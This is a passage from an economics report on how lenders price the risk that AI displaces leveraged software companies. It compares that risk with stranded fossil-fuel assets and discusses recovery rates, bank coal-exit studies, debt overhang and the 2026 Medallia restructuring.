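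| Estimate | Loans covered | Recovery rate | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | Most private credit defaults so far | Over 75% | Under 0.75% |
| Moody's | Senior loans with regular financial tests | 66% | 1.0% |
| Moody's | Senior loans without them | 57% | 1.3% |
| John Zito of Apollo | Private credit to a typical small or mid-sized software company | 20–40% | 1.8–2.4% |

Zito's range is one executive's judgement, and Medallia's loans were worth more than his range even at 60 cents on the dollar. But Medallia is a large company with $200 million of earnings, and Zito was talking about smaller ones. Fitch's figure doesn't show that lenders recovered very little in some cases. The 66% is also uncertain, because only seven loans in Moody's sample had strong covenants, according to InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody's says*. Both of Moody's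 rates are below their long-term averages of 75% and 64%.

That decline began before the software sell-off, and AI is not its main cause. Law360's *Debt Deals Drop Ch. 11 Recoveries To 10-Year Low, Fitch Says* links poor recoveries to liability management exercises, in which a company rearranges its debts, often benefiting some lenders at the expense of others. Weak covenants can also let a borrower move assets out of lenders' reach, a particular danger with software because a company can transfer ownership of code with a signature. Lenders have become more careful. Octus reports that when Cotality, a property-data and software company, tried to refinance $5.3 billion of debt, it had to revise the covenants several times before investors would buy.

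Early recovery figures can also be too high, because a restructured company may default again. In an analysis of 1,173 borrowers by David Hamilton of Moody's Analytics, described in Alternative Credit Investor, more than a third of distressed restructurings ended in an outright default or another restructuring. If lenders value their claims at 90 cents on the dollar after a restructuring, but a third of the companies later default and pay 40 cents, the average recovery is about 73 cents. Over 70% of the outright defaults that followed a distressed exchange came within two years. For Medallia, that period runs until the middle of 2028.

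## The comparison with stranded fossil-fuel assets

Lenders to coal and oil companies have also had to consider that collateral might stop earning money much sooner than expected. In 2011 the research group Carbon Tracker began to warn that most of the fossil fuel reserves owned by listed companies might have to stay in the ground. Studies of how banks and investors responded include some of the few tests of what companies do when their financing becomes more expensive or disappears.

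### What makes an asset stranded

A stranded asset loses its value well before the end of the life its owners and lenders had assumed. Suppose a power company builds a coal plant for $1 billion and expects to run it for 40 years. Normal depreciation lowers the plant's book value by $25 million a year, to $750 million after ten years. If a new law then closes the plant, the remaining $750 million is stranded. If electricity prices instead slump for two years and recover, the owner has a cyclical loss, but the plant is as useful as before. If another company had bought the plant for $200 million more than its likely earnings justified, the extra $200 million would be an overpayment.

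| Asset | What owners and lenders assumed | What would strand it | A loss that only looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | It runs for 40 years | A law closes it after ten | Electricity prices slump for two years |
| Software code | It supports the product for years, with updates | An AI tool does the same job | Programmers replace an old module on schedule |
| Customer contracts | Nine in ten customers renew each year | Renewals drop for good | Customers cancel in a recession and later return |
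| Goodwill from a buyout | The business will earn enough to justify its price | AI takes the customers who would have justified it | The buyer paid too much |

Customers usually pay until their contracts expire, so the contracts themselves rarely become stranded. Instead, the owner loses the renewals it expected. If customers pay $100 million this year and 90% of that revenue renews each year, they will pay a total of $1 billion over time. If the renewal rate drops to 70%, the total falls by two-thirds to $333 million, even though next year's revenue is only $20 million lower than the owner expected.

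Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify, such as code and contracts. A goodwill write-down does not show why the value was lost. Suppose a private equity firm paid $2 billion for a software company in 2021, and the company is now worth $600 million. If higher interest rates and slower growth would have reduced its value to $1.2 billion even without AI, then AI stranded $600 million, and the other $800 million of the loss is unrelated to AI. But the $1.2 billion is an estimate of what the company would be worth without AI, so analysts could disagree widely about how much value AI stranded.

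Researchers can use a physical limit on carbon emissions to estimate how much fossil fuel must go unused. According to *Being Stranded with Fossil Fuel Reserves?* (Delis, de Greiff and Ongena, 2019), total carbon dioxide emissions must not exceed 2,900 billion metric tons for a good chance of keeping global warming below 2°C, and people had already emitted about 1,900 billion by 2011. Burning all current reserves would add nearly 2,900 billion, so about two-thirds of them would have to stay in the ground. The paper cites one estimate that about a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and more than 80% of coal reserves are unusable. Nobody can make a similar calculation for software, because there is no fixed limit on how much of it customers will keep.

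Research on patents comes closer to the software case. Ma's *Technological Obsolescence* uses patent data to measure how outdated companies' technology was becoming. Companies with more obsolete technology later grew more slowly, and their shares returned 7% a year less than those of companies with less obsolete technology. Ma attributes the poor returns to systematic overestimation, identified from analysts' forecasts, so shareholders, at least, have been slow to notice when knowledge loses its value.

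### When lenders began to charge for fossil-fuel risk

Banks were slow too. Delis and colleagues matched syndicated loans made between 2007 and 2016 with the reserves that fossil-fuel companies reported. In simplified form, they measured each company's exposure to climate policy as:

exposure = sum over countries of (share of reserves in the country × strictness of its climate policy)

A company with 80% of its reserves in a country that scores 70 for strictness, and 20% in a country that scores 20, has an exposure of 60. The researchers compared what banks charged highly exposed companies with what they charged less exposed ones and companies in other industries. Among other things, they controlled for anything that changed at a particular bank in a particular year.

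Over the whole period, banks charged exposed companies no significant premium. From 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement, companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher paid 15.4 basis points more. A related estimate based on the value of fossil-fuel reserves was about 16 basis points for a company with average reserves, which added $1.5 million to the cost of a typical loan.

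These figures are fragile. The estimate by Delis and colleagues rose from 2 basis points in a February 2019 draft to 15.4 in the December version. The journal version, by Delis, de Greiff and colleagues (2024), extends the data back to 2002 and finds that banks priced the risk "especially after 2015", which suggests that they charged something for it before then. The data end in 2016, so they cover only about a year of lending after the Paris agreement of December 2015. Oil prices had also collapsed, although controlling for the price of crude oil did not change the result in the December 2019 version.

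The same three researchers reached the opposite conclusion about banks in another paper. *Being Stranded on the Carbon Bubble?* (Ongena, Beyene and colleagues) found that bond investors charged fossil-fuel companies for the risk of stranded reserves, but banks in the syndicated loan market did not. The companies then relied less on bonds and more on bank loans. When one group of investors reprices a company, the company can therefore avoid much of the extra cost for as long as another group is slower to react.

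If lenders recover 60 cents on the dollar, a premium of 16 basis points covers an extra 0.4% chance of default each year, or about 1.6% over a four-year loan. Even that may look too small for companies that could lose most of their reserves, but it could be enough if the worst losses are decades away and another lender will refinance the loan before then. Each bank can therefore price its own loan correctly even if the industry as a whole keeps borrowing against reserves it will never sell.

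Lenders' delay in repricing fossil-fuel companies resembles what happened in software. Banks began to charge fossil-fuel companies a clear premium about four years after Carbon Tracker's first warning, if they charged one at all. Avalos and colleagues found no extra spread on private software loans at the end of 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. These two cases make it unwise to treat an unchanged loan spread as evidence that a borrower is safe, though they don't establish a rule.

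### What happened when banks left coal

Refusing to lend had a much larger effect than charging more. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studied banks that promised to limit or end their financing of coal. These banks had provided 60% of the coal industry's debt financing before adopting the policies.

A simple comparison of coal companies before and after the policies could mislead, because companies in decline may also want to borrow less. Green and Vallee therefore compared different banks' lending to the same company in the same year, and found that banks with strong policies lent significantly less. They then measured how exposed each company was to the policies, roughly as follows:

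exposure = sum over banks of (bank's share of the company's earlier borrowing × strength of the bank's coal policy)

A mining company that did 70% of its borrowing from a bank whose policy later scored 0.8, and the rest from banks without a policy, has an exposure of 0.56. One that did only 20% of its borrowing from the same bank has an exposure of 0.16. The companies chose their banks before the policies existed, so the difference in exposure is unlikely to reflect how much they later wanted to borrow.

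Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher issued 20% less debt a year. The effect was larger for small companies, mining companies and those with little business outside coal. There was little sign that other banks or shareholders replaced the money. Exposed companies shrank, and their power plants were more likely to close in the years after the Paris agreement. The journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies cut emissions by 0.62 billion tons, down from one billion in the January 2024 draft.

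Borrowers can replace lenders more easily when only a few leave. Green and Vallee cite a study of Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that reduced certain companies' access to banks. The study found that those companies fully replaced the lost credit. Another study found that bank policies against mountaintop coal mining had no effect, apparently because the banks did not follow them.

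For software companies, the danger therefore depends on how many lenders withdraw at once. A few managers account for much of BDCs' software lending, so they could cut off much of the credit available to a company that needs to refinance. Small companies with a single product would probably suffer most, as small coal-focused companies did.

Banks withdrew from coal largely under pressure from activists, investors and regulators, even from borrowers that were still profitable. The plant closures therefore give a fairly clean estimate of the effect of losing credit. That effect is harder to isolate in software. If lenders leave a software company because they expect its customers to leave, and it then shrinks, the cause could be either the lost credit or the lost customers.

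### How much selling shares raises the cost of capital

Investors who sell a company's shares have much less power over it than banks that stop lending to it. Berk and van Binsbergen (*The impact of impact investing*, 2025) calculate that investors who refuse to own polluting companies have raised those companies' cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, according to Powell (*Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, 2026).

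The effect is small because these investors hold only about 2% of wealth and others are willing to buy what they sell. Clean and polluting companies' shares also move closely together, with a correlation of 0.93, so buyers take on little new risk. If 2% of investors refuse to own polluting companies, the other 98% each have to hold only about 2% more of those shares. The effect would reach one percentage point only if 84% of investors refused. The remaining 16% would then have to hold about six times as many polluting shares as before, and would want a much higher return for doing so.

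The estimate comes mainly from a model. Berk and van Binsbergen looked for an effect in real share prices and found none distinguishable from zero, but their test was so imprecise that it had almost a 50% chance of getting the direction wrong. *Asset Returns as Carbon Taxes*, by Chittaro, Piazzesi and colleagues, describes other research that has found small but positive premiums on polluting companies' shares.

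Their argument applies to only part of the repricing of software. An investor who avoids coal on principle still expects the company to make money, so other investors will pay nearly the old price. If investors in general expect a software company to lose its customers, its shares can fall by half without any change in the cost of equity. But the argument makes it doubtful that panic selling by some investors could raise the cost of equity by several percentage points for long, since others could buy the shares. Private loans are different because few lenders know the borrower well enough to step in.

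### Whether dearer capital changes what a company does

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, come closest to testing whether repricing changes a company's behavior. They argue that a higher cost of capital makes polluting companies dirtier, because old methods bring in cash sooner than new ones. Their 2024 version values a project in the same way as a share with no displacement hazard, by dividing next year's cash flow by the cost of capital minus the growth rate. Suppose a cement company can either keep its old kilns or install cleaner ones:

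| Project | Cash flow next year ($m) | Yearly growth | Value at 8% ($m) | Value at 9% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old kilns | 10 | 0% | 125 | 111 |
| Install cleaner kilns | 5 | 4% | 125 | 100 |

At 8% the company has no reason to prefer either. At 9% both projects are worth less, but the cleaner kilns lose more value because most of their cash comes later, so the company keeps the old ones. In late 2023 the Danish energy company Ørsted, a former oil and gas producer, cancelled two wind projects off New Jersey and wrote off $4 billion. Its head of US operations blamed rising interest rates.

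Hartzmark and Shue tested the idea on US-listed companies from 2002 to 2020, using greenhouse gas emissions per million dollars of revenue. When the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, the dirtiest fifth of companies emitted 6.2 tons more per million dollars of revenue over the next year. Emissions from the cleanest fifth, mostly in industries such as insurance and healthcare, hardly changed. Polluting companies in financial distress emitted roughly 40 to 75 tons more.

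These results support the idea that repricing can entrench an old business, but the effects are modest. The dirtiest companies emitted about 1,309 tons per million dollars of revenue, so an increase of 6.2 tons is only 0.5%. Distress has a larger effect of about 3% to 6%.

The 6.2-ton estimate also depends on an indirect measure of each company's cost of capital, which the researchers inferred from its share price and a mechanical forecast of its cash flows. If the forecast misses a fall in expected profits, the cost of capital will appear to rise. Two other tests make it less likely that this explains the whole result. After the same fall in industry profits, polluting companies with heavy debts increased their emissions more than those with lighter debts. And when unusually strong investor demand for dividends raised the share prices of high-dividend companies, the polluters among them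 cut their emissions more than other polluters did.

A software company faces a similar choice between selling its old product for as long as possible and rebuilding it around AI, which costs money now and pays off later. A higher cost of capital makes the old product relatively more attractive. But emissions are a distant proxy for this decision, and Hartzmark and Shue did not study whether polluting companies lost customers as a result.

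Powell describes a calculation that considers how customers affect total emissions. It uses two imaginary companies, one dirty and one clean, each with $35 billion of sales. If the companies are in different industries, making the dirty one's capital a percentage point more expensive than the clean one's raises total emissions by 83,720 tons, or less than 0.2%. Customers who need cement can't buy insurance instead, so the dirty company loses few sales. If the companies are in the same industry and investors favor the cleaner one, total emissions fall by 18,326 tons because customers can switch. A software company with AI-native competitors is closer to the second case, and may lose sales as well as cling to its old product.

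Lenders can also encourage borrowers to change by tying loan terms to what they do. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2026) uses US Census data to compare companies whose lenders faced different risks of paying for environmental damage. Where lenders faced less risk, borrowers polluted more and invested 14.7% less in reducing pollution. Lenders facing more risk charged more, which gave borrowers a financial reason to clean up. In software, charging a higher rate regardless of what the borrower does would not reward it for adapting, but a lender could offer a lower margin if the borrower rebuilds its product and keeps its customers.

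### Lenders who protect their old loans

Financiers can also slow a new technology by refusing to fund it. Degryse, Roukny and Tielens (2022), in *Asset Overhang and Technological Change*, use "asset overhang" for a financier's reluctance to fund a technology that would devalue its existing loans. This differs from debt overhang, in which a company's own debts discourage it from investing.

In their model, a start-up needs money from a bank, and its founder has to have a reason to work hard. Suppose the project costs $10 million and earns $20 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 80% if the founder works hard and 40% if the founder slacks off, but slacking off is worth $1 million to the founder. Leaving out collateral, the founder works hard only if:

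founder's reward for success ≥ $1 million / (0.8 − 0.4) = $2.5 million

The bank can keep the other $17.5 million. Its expected profit is therefore 0.8 × $17.5 million − $10 million, or $4 million, so a bank with no other loans would lend.

Now suppose that the start-up's success would cost the bank $6 million on its loans to older companies. The expected loss is 0.8 × $6 million, or $4.8 million, which exceeds the $4 million profit, so the bank refuses. A second bank with only $2 million at risk has an expected loss of $1.6 million and would lend. Once the first bank realizes this, it does better to compete for the loan and earn some of the profit, because it will suffer the damage whoever lends. The least exposed lender therefore determines whether the start-up can borrow from anyone.

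Degryse and colleagues tested the model on data from Belgian companies between 2008 and 2018. They used tax records and sales between businesses to identify companies that lost sales or asset value when others near them developed or adopted green technology. They then used a national loan register to measure how much each bank had lent to the companies at risk.

Degryse and colleagues found that developers of green technology that would substantially harm every bank's old loans (one standard deviation on their measure) were 4.4 percentage points less likely to get bank credit than developers whose technology would do no harm. For companies that bought or sold existing green technology, the gap was 1.0 point. A version of the paper from four months earlier reported gaps of 5.9 and 0.5 points, so the exact sizes are uncertain. As the model predicts, most of the effect disappeared when at least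 one bank had little to lose, and the least exposed bank was 8.4 points more likely than any other to make the loan. Disruptive projects may also be riskier in ways the data do not capture, which could explain part of the gap.

*Bank specialization and corporate innovation* (Degryse, De Jonghe and colleagues, 2024) connects asset overhang with banks that concentrate on particular industries. In theory, specialization could help or hinder innovation. A lender that knows software well is better at recognizing a good new product, but it probably also has more loans to the companies that the product would hurt.

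Asset overhang is unlikely to stop AI-native competitors from raising money, since they rely mainly on equity from venture capital funds and other investors, many of whom have no software loans to protect. Venture investors can also have conflicts of interest. Degryse and colleagues report that several turned down Olive, a start-up that used AI to automate routine healthcare work, because they had backed companies with a rival technology. But a start-up needs only a few willing investors. A funding shortage is more likely in a narrow specialty, where the only people able to judge a project have already invested in its rivals.

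Asset overhang could matter more for incumbents that want to change. Many BDCs lend to the same software companies. If one company asks for $50 million to build an AI product that would take customers from two of its lenders' other borrowers, the lenders may lose more on their existing loans than they gain on the new one. No study has tested whether private credit funds refuse such requests. Refusals would slow the incumbents' adaptation without protecting the funds' loans from AI-native competitors.

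### Where the comparison fails

Climate policy can strand a coal plant while its customers still want the electricity. Green and Vallee note that world coal production was still growing when they wrote. Losing credit can therefore close a plant that would otherwise have stayed in business. A software company whose customers switch to AI tools will lose revenue even if lenders keep funding it, so losing credit probably accounts for less of its decline. Governments can also delay a climate law or compensate the owners of a closed plant, while AI-native competitors have no reason to slow down or compensate the companies they displace.

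Physical assets make it easier to keep an old business going. A cement company can run an old kiln for years with little new investment, which is why a higher cost of capital can lead it to keep the kiln. A software company that stops improving its product gives customers a reason to leave, so it can't earn cash from the old product for as long. But rebuilding software takes less equipment than replacing a kiln, and AI coding tools are making it cheaper. Software companies with large buyout loans can't fund this work from revenue, but a company with little debt may be able to, and if so, a higher cost of capital will matter less to it than it did to polluters.

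The speed of the change also affects how much investors lose. At an 8% discount rate, a coal plant that earns $10 million a year for 40 years is worth $119 million. Cutting its life to 20 years lowers its value by 18%, to $98 million. A software product that earns the same amount a year for ten years is worth $67 million, and halving its life lowers its value by 40%. Lenders also have less time to correct a mistake. A four-year delay in pricing the risk is a tenth of the coal plant's expected life, but more than half the term of a seven-year software loan.

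## Whether dearer capital stops incumbents from adapting

Coal companies shrank after banks stopped lending to them. Investors who expect AI to take a software company's customers could do similar damage if they leave the company too short of money to adapt. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The repricing changes how much the company can borrow, or what it pays.
2. The company needs outside money to adapt.
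3. Without that money, it invests less in AI.
4. Customers leave because it invests less.

### When a lower loan price reaches the company

A fall in the traded price of a company's loan costs the company nothing until it has to refinance. If the contract allows it, a company with spare cash can gain by buying back its own debt at the lower price.

Many of the seven-year loans from 2021 and 2022 required little repayment of principal before maturity, according to CFi.CN's *AI重创软件股 650亿债务墙2028逼近* (2026), so almost all the debt falls due at once. Struta counts about $80 billion of software debt due in 2026 and $386 billion due in 2028 and 2029. The latter figure must include far more than the $65 billion of leveraged loans due in those two years.

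Some companies went to the market sooner. The photo-products company Shutterfly, which Apollo owns, made concessions on its debt in June 2026. Its bond documents stated that AI image creation could affect demand, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Apollo's Shutterfly Debt Concessions Highlight AI and Competitive Pressures* (2026). But at least some software borrowers still had options for managing their debts in the autumn. The healthcare software company symplr (2026) announced in October that it had completed a refinancing, and in November Cloud Software Group (2026) was offering to buy back up to $2 billion of its 9% notes at least two years early.

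Repricing can also affect a company before its loan falls due. A company that wants another $100 million in 2026 to rebuild its product around AI has to accept that year's terms and may need its existing lenders' consent. Managers who expect trouble refinancing in 2028 may save cash now instead of spending it on the product.

### Which companies need outside money

Many companies pay for new products mostly out of what they earn. In *Credit Crunches, Asset Prices and Technological Change*, Araujo, Cao and colleagues used a survey of how almost 15,000 European manufacturers financed investment. Slightly more than half of the money came from the companies themselves and about 26.5% from banks. Around two-thirds of the companies said they financed innovation the same way as other investments.

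A profitable listed software company with little debt can do the same. A 40% fall in its share price leaves its cash unchanged. The fall hurts mainly when the company wants to use shares to buy something, such as an AI start-up. A $500 million purchase would require 5 million new shares at $100 each, but 8.3 million at $60.

A company that has been through a leveraged buyout may have much less to spend. Consider two companies that each have EBITDA of $300 million and spend $60 million a year on taxes and equipment. One has no debt, and the other owes $1.8 billion, or six times EBITDA. Both want to spend $100 million a year on an AI rebuild. The table leaves out the tax savings from interest payments.

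| Company | Interest rate | Yearly interest ($m) | Left for the rebuild ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | – | 0 | 240 |
| $1.8 billion of debt, in 2021 | 5% | 90 | 150 |
| The same debt in 2026 | 8.6% | 155 | 85 |
| The same debt, refinanced at a margin 3 points higher | 11.6% | 209 | 31 |

The indebted company could have afforded the rebuild at 2021 interest rates but cannot afford all of it in 2026. The higher base rate has already added $65 million a year to its interest costs. Lenders' fear of AI would add another $54 million, but only after the company refinances.

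The private equity fund that owns the company could make up the shortfall itself. Whether it wants to depends on how much of the benefit would go to the lenders.

### Why owners may refuse a good investment

Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, an early version of an article that appeared in 1977, explained why owners sometimes refuse to pay for an investment that is worth more than it costs. Economists call the problem debt overhang. It arises when a company might not be able to repay its debts in full, so that part of any improvement goes to its lenders. Owners who have to supply the money will invest only if:

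rise in the company's value > cost of the investment + rise in the value of its debt

Suppose a company owes $100 million and is equally likely to be worth $120 million or $60 million. An AI rebuild would cost $15 million and add $25 million to its value in either case.

| | Business does well ($m) | Business does badly ($m) | Average ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rebuild: lenders get | 100 | 60 | 80 |
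| Without the rebuild: owners get | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| With the rebuild: lenders get | 100 | 85 | 92.5 |
| With the rebuild: owners get, before paying for it | 45 | 0 | 22.5 |

The rebuild would create $10 million of value after its $15 million cost. But the owners refuse because they would pay the full cost and gain an average of only $12.5 million. The other $12.5 million would go to the lenders.

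The example does not depend on the loan's market price. If the owners were sure that the business would do well, they would expect to gain the full $25 million and would pay for the rebuild, however low the loan's price. The overhang arises because the owners see a real risk that the company will lose its customers, and it can begin years before the company has to refinance. Myers adds that if investors expect the company to pass up good investments later, the company is worth less today and its debt is riskier, which makes owners less willing to invest now.

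Debt overhang is probably worst at companies whose debt trades at very low prices. Struta reports that the lowest-graded debt of Quest Software, owned by the private equity firm Clearlake, was trading at about 25 cents on the dollar in March 2026. Investors who pay so little for the debt must think the owners' stake, which ranks behind it, is worth almost nothing.

Debt overhang discourages only some kinds of spending. If the $15 million rebuild added $50 million when the business did well and nothing when it did badly, it would still add $25 million on average. The owners would now get all of that gain, so they would pay for the rebuild. They would even pay for a $15 million project that added $40 million in the good case and destroyed $20 million in the bad one, because they would gain $20 million on average before the cost. The company as a whole would lose an average of $5 million after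 the cost, and the lenders would bear the loss in the bad case.

Heavy debt may push a software company into a risky AI bet instead of stopping it from investing. The company is most likely to neglect work that limits the damage in bad times, such as fixing faults, improving security and keeping existing customers satisfied.

### How lenders can remove the obstacle

Lenders also gain from the rebuild, so they have a reason to help. They could cut the debt from $100 million to $90 million on condition that the owners pay for the rebuild. Alternatively, a new lender could provide the $15 million and be repaid before the old lenders. The table assumes the new lender charges no interest.

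| Arrangement | Old lenders' average ($m) | Owners' average, after any costs they pay ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| No rebuild | 80 | 10 |
| Debt cut to $90 million, on condition that the owners pay for the rebuild | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Debt cut to $80 million, with no condition | 80 | 20 |
| New senior loan of $15 million | 85 | 15 |

The condition matters because if the lenders cut the debt to $90 million without it, the owners could skip the rebuild and expect $15 million, more than the $12.5 million they would get by paying for it. Without the condition, the lenders would have to cut the debt to $80 million before the owners were willing to rebuild, and the lenders would then gain nothing.

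New money must also rank ahead of the old debt. A lender who ranked behind the old debt would get nothing in the bad case and would need $30 million in the good case to break even. The owners would be left with $15 million in the good case instead of $20 million, so they would refuse.

Existing lenders may hesitate to give up repayment priority, since a company could also use the new borrowing to fund a worse investment. Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) find that the best arrangement gives the original debt some priority but leaves room for later borrowing.

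Lenders can also use covenants to stop owners from taking cash out of the company. If the company's value in the example already includes $15 million of such cash, spending it on the rebuild raises the two possible values to $130 million and $70 million. The owners' average rises from $10 million to $15 million, so they agree to the rebuild. But this works only while the company has cash, and one that has been losing customers may have little left.

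Myers considered renegotiation possible but costly. Owners who want a bigger write-down have reason to understate the rebuild's value, so lenders have to estimate it themselves. A condition can also be hard to enforce. A company could add a chatbot to its old product and declare the rebuild finished, and a court would struggle to decide whether it had done what it promised.

Agreement is harder with many lenders, because each would prefer the others to write off their loans. According to 9fin's figures, Blackstone alone held about $1.5 billion of Medallia's $2.8 billion debt. That share gave it a leading role in the talks. A company whose debt is spread more evenly may find it harder to get a deal.

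Short-term loans are another remedy, because debt that falls due before the owners decide whether to invest does not distort that decision. But a company with short-term loans has to refinance often, and may have to do so when nobody wants to lend.

### What happened when loans fell due at a bad time

The credit crisis that began in August 2007 shows how much that timing can matter. *Corporate Debt Maturity and the Real Effects of the 2007 Credit Crisis* (Almeida, Campello and colleagues) compared companies whose long-term debt largely fell due just after the third quarter of 2007 with otherwise similar companies. Companies had chosen their repayment dates before the crisis, so having debt due in early 2008 was mostly a matter of bad luck rather than bad management.

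The unlucky companies cut quarterly investment as a share of capital by 2.5 percentage points more than the others did. For a company with $400 million of capital, that is an extra cut of $10 million each quarter. Scott Weisbenner, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that these companies "suffered profoundly" and fell behind companies whose debt was due a couple of years earlier or a few years later.

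This is strong evidence that trouble refinancing can reduce investment even at sound companies. But it measures capital spending, while a software company adapting to AI spends mostly on programmers, data and computing.

Duval, Hong and Timmer (2017), in *Financial Frictions and the Great Productivity Slowdown*, come closer to that kind of spending. They studied companies in 15 advanced economies around the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Their measures of financial weakness were a company's debt before the crisis and the share of it due within a year. In simplified form, they estimated:

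change in productivity growth = b × weakness + c × (weakness × tightening of credit) + country-and-industry effect + controls

Credit tightening is measured by the rise in the cost of insuring against default by the country's banks. The coefficient *c* indicates whether financial weakness did more harm where banks were in more trouble. The country-and-industry effect limits the comparison to companies in the same country and industry.

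Productivity growth fell more after the crisis at financially weaker companies, especially in countries where credit tightened most. The gap opened in 2009 and widened in later years. Duval and colleagues calculate that financial weakness may account for up to a third of the slowdown in productivity growth within companies. In the published version (Duval, Hong and colleagues, 2020), the estimate is still about a third.

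Weaker companies also made deeper cuts to intangible investment, such as research and staff training, and Duval and colleagues suggest this partly explains their slower productivity growth. A company short of cash has good reason to cut this spending first, since it cannot easily pledge research as collateral and may wait years for it to produce sales. An AI rebuild is also hard to borrow against and may take years to produce sales.

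When Duval and colleagues repeated the exercise for the recession that followed the dot-com crash, companies with weak finances did not suffer a larger fall in productivity growth than others. They attribute the difference from the 2008 crisis to that year's huge shock to credit supply. Credit in 2026 was plentiful for most companies, though scarce for some software borrowers, so the typical company may not face much of a credit squeeze.

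### What happened when banks forgave debt

If debt holds companies back, reducing it should help them. *Snow and Leverage* (Giroud, Mueller and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 115 debt restructurings at Austrian ski hotels. Before the restructurings, the average hotel's debt was 2.4 times the book value of its assets.

Comparing hotels by how much debt relief they received is misleading. Those that received less improved more, perhaps because banks forgave less when they expected a hotel to recover anyway. The study used snowfall to get around this problem. Banks had little reason to forgive the debt of a hotel that got into trouble after unusually bad snow, since weak demand was a likely cause. They forgave more when a hotel got into trouble despite unusually good snow, which made debt overhang a more likely cause.

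The researchers could therefore use past snowfall as a proxy for luck in getting debt relief. They also checked, in more than 2,000 hotels that had not restructured, that past snowfall had no direct effect on later improvement.

Debt fell by an average of 23% relative to assets, and the researchers estimate that a reduction of this size raised the return on assets by 28%. Sales rose, while overhead costs and wages fell. Some of the wages went to the owners and their families, so the drop may mean that owners stopped taking money out once they had a reason to care about the hotel's future.

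The results support Myers's view that too much debt weakens owners' efforts, but they do not show that debt relief leads to more investment in new technology, because the restructurings had to exclude any investment that was not essential to making the hotel profitable again. The hotels were also small family businesses run by their owners. Managers of a software company who own few shares may respond less to debt relief.

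Software lenders could similarly compare a borrower with its direct competitors. If the borrower is losing customers while its less indebted competitors keep theirs, debt may be part of the problem, and forgiving some of it could help. If they are all losing customers to AI tools, giving the borrower more time is less useful than it was for a hotel after a bad winter, because snow usually comes back.

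### AI investment at indebted companies in 2026

Medallia's owner, Thoma Bravo, faced a choice much like the one in Myers's example. Nicastro reports in *Medallia Lands $150M, New Owners and a Fresh AI Roadmap* that lenders had asked Thoma Bravo over the previous year for more than $500 million to reduce Medallia's debt. After a $500 million payment, Medallia would still have owed about $2.3 billion, more than the lenders' own valuations of the business. Nearly all the benefit would have gone to the lenders, and Thoma Bravo refused.

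The lenders who took over Medallia put in $150 million of new capital. Daily Research News Online's *Medallia Completes Recap, Seeks Fresh Start* (2026) reports that the deal was complete by August 4. The company's planned products include AI systems that find the cause of customers' complaints and deal with them without human help.

The takeover supports the idea that creditors can speed up a company's adaptation. If the restructuring halved Medallia's debt payments of about $300 million a year, it would free about $150 million every year, as much as the lenders put in once. A Blackstone executive said the lenders would invest in Medallia and not strip it, according to MarTech's *Medallia survived, but the real story should worry marketers*. But lenders who have just taken over a company need to reassure its customers, so their spending will be better evidence than this statement.

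It is unclear how much AI investment the old debt had prevented. Medallia had committed $500 million to AI before the takeover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone-Led Creditors Take Over Ailing Software Firm Medallia* (2026). Its chief executive said the deal changed the pace of a transformation that was well under way.

Medallia may also be unusual. Gustavo Schwed, a finance professor and former private equity investor, asked "How many more of these are there?" in Singh and McNeely (2026), *Software Buyout King Orlando Bravo Attempts an AI-Era Reboot*.

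New buyouts could bring in owners with money to spend, but fewer took place. PYMNTS's *Software Deals Hit COVID-Era Lows Amid AI Disruption* (2026) reports that the value of software buyouts fell to $50 billion in the first five months of 2026, from $88 billion a year earlier. About 64% of private equity firms in an EY survey that Struta cites said the risk of AI disruption had made them more selective about software.

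The fall in buyouts is weak evidence that expensive capital is stopping companies from adapting. Most of the money in a buyout goes to the previous owners, not into the product. Advisers told the *Financial Times* that buyers could not work out what a software company would be worth once AI had changed its business, which would deter them even if loans were cheap. Some deals still went ahead. *Thoma Bravo finds the SaaSpocalypse hasn’t killed off all the deals* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in September that Thoma Bravo was selling a $1.5 billion stake in Imprivata, a healthcare cybersecurity and software company.

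A better test would copy the design of the study of the 2007 crisis. The software sell-off of early 2026 was sudden, so researchers could compare companies whose loans happened to fall due that spring with similar companies whose loans run until 2029, and see which spent more on AI. Job cuts would be a poor substitute for spending figures, since a company may lay off programmers because AI does their work or because it has given up on improving its product.

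### From less investment to fewer customers

Customers may take years to leave a company that cuts its AI spending. Suppose a company has $1 billion in subscription revenue. Customers renew 90% of it each year if the company spends $100 million a year on AI features, and 85% if it does not. New sales are the same either way.

| Year | Revenue from existing customers with the spending ($m) | Without it ($m) | Difference ($m) |
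|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 850 | 50 |
| 2 | 810 | 723 | 88 |
| 3 | 729 | 614 | 115 |
| 4 | 656 | 522 | 134 |

If 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue is profit, the AI features bring in less than their yearly cost until the fourth year. An owner who hopes to sell the company in three years, or a lender whose loan falls due in two, may prefer not to spend money on them. A study that looked for lost customers after one year could also miss most of the damage.

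The claim that spending helps a company keep its customers is the least tested part of the argument. The Austrian hotels' sales rose after banks forgave their debt, but the hotels weren't facing a new, cheaper substitute for what they sold. AI spending may not save a product if customers can get the same result from a general AI tool. Nicastro reports that analysts doubt whether Medallia can show its clients enough benefit as AI makes it cheaper to find out what customers think. However, the research firm Gartner found that revenue at the sellers of such software it ranks grew by an average of 22% in 2025. Demand had not collapsed, so a well-funded company has a reasonable chance of keeping its customers.

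AI may also make adaptation cheaper. If coding agents halved the cost of the $100 million rebuild, the indebted company in the earlier example could pay for it in 2026 with $35 million to spare. But after refinancing at the higher margin, it would still be $19 million short.

### When a squeeze helps companies change

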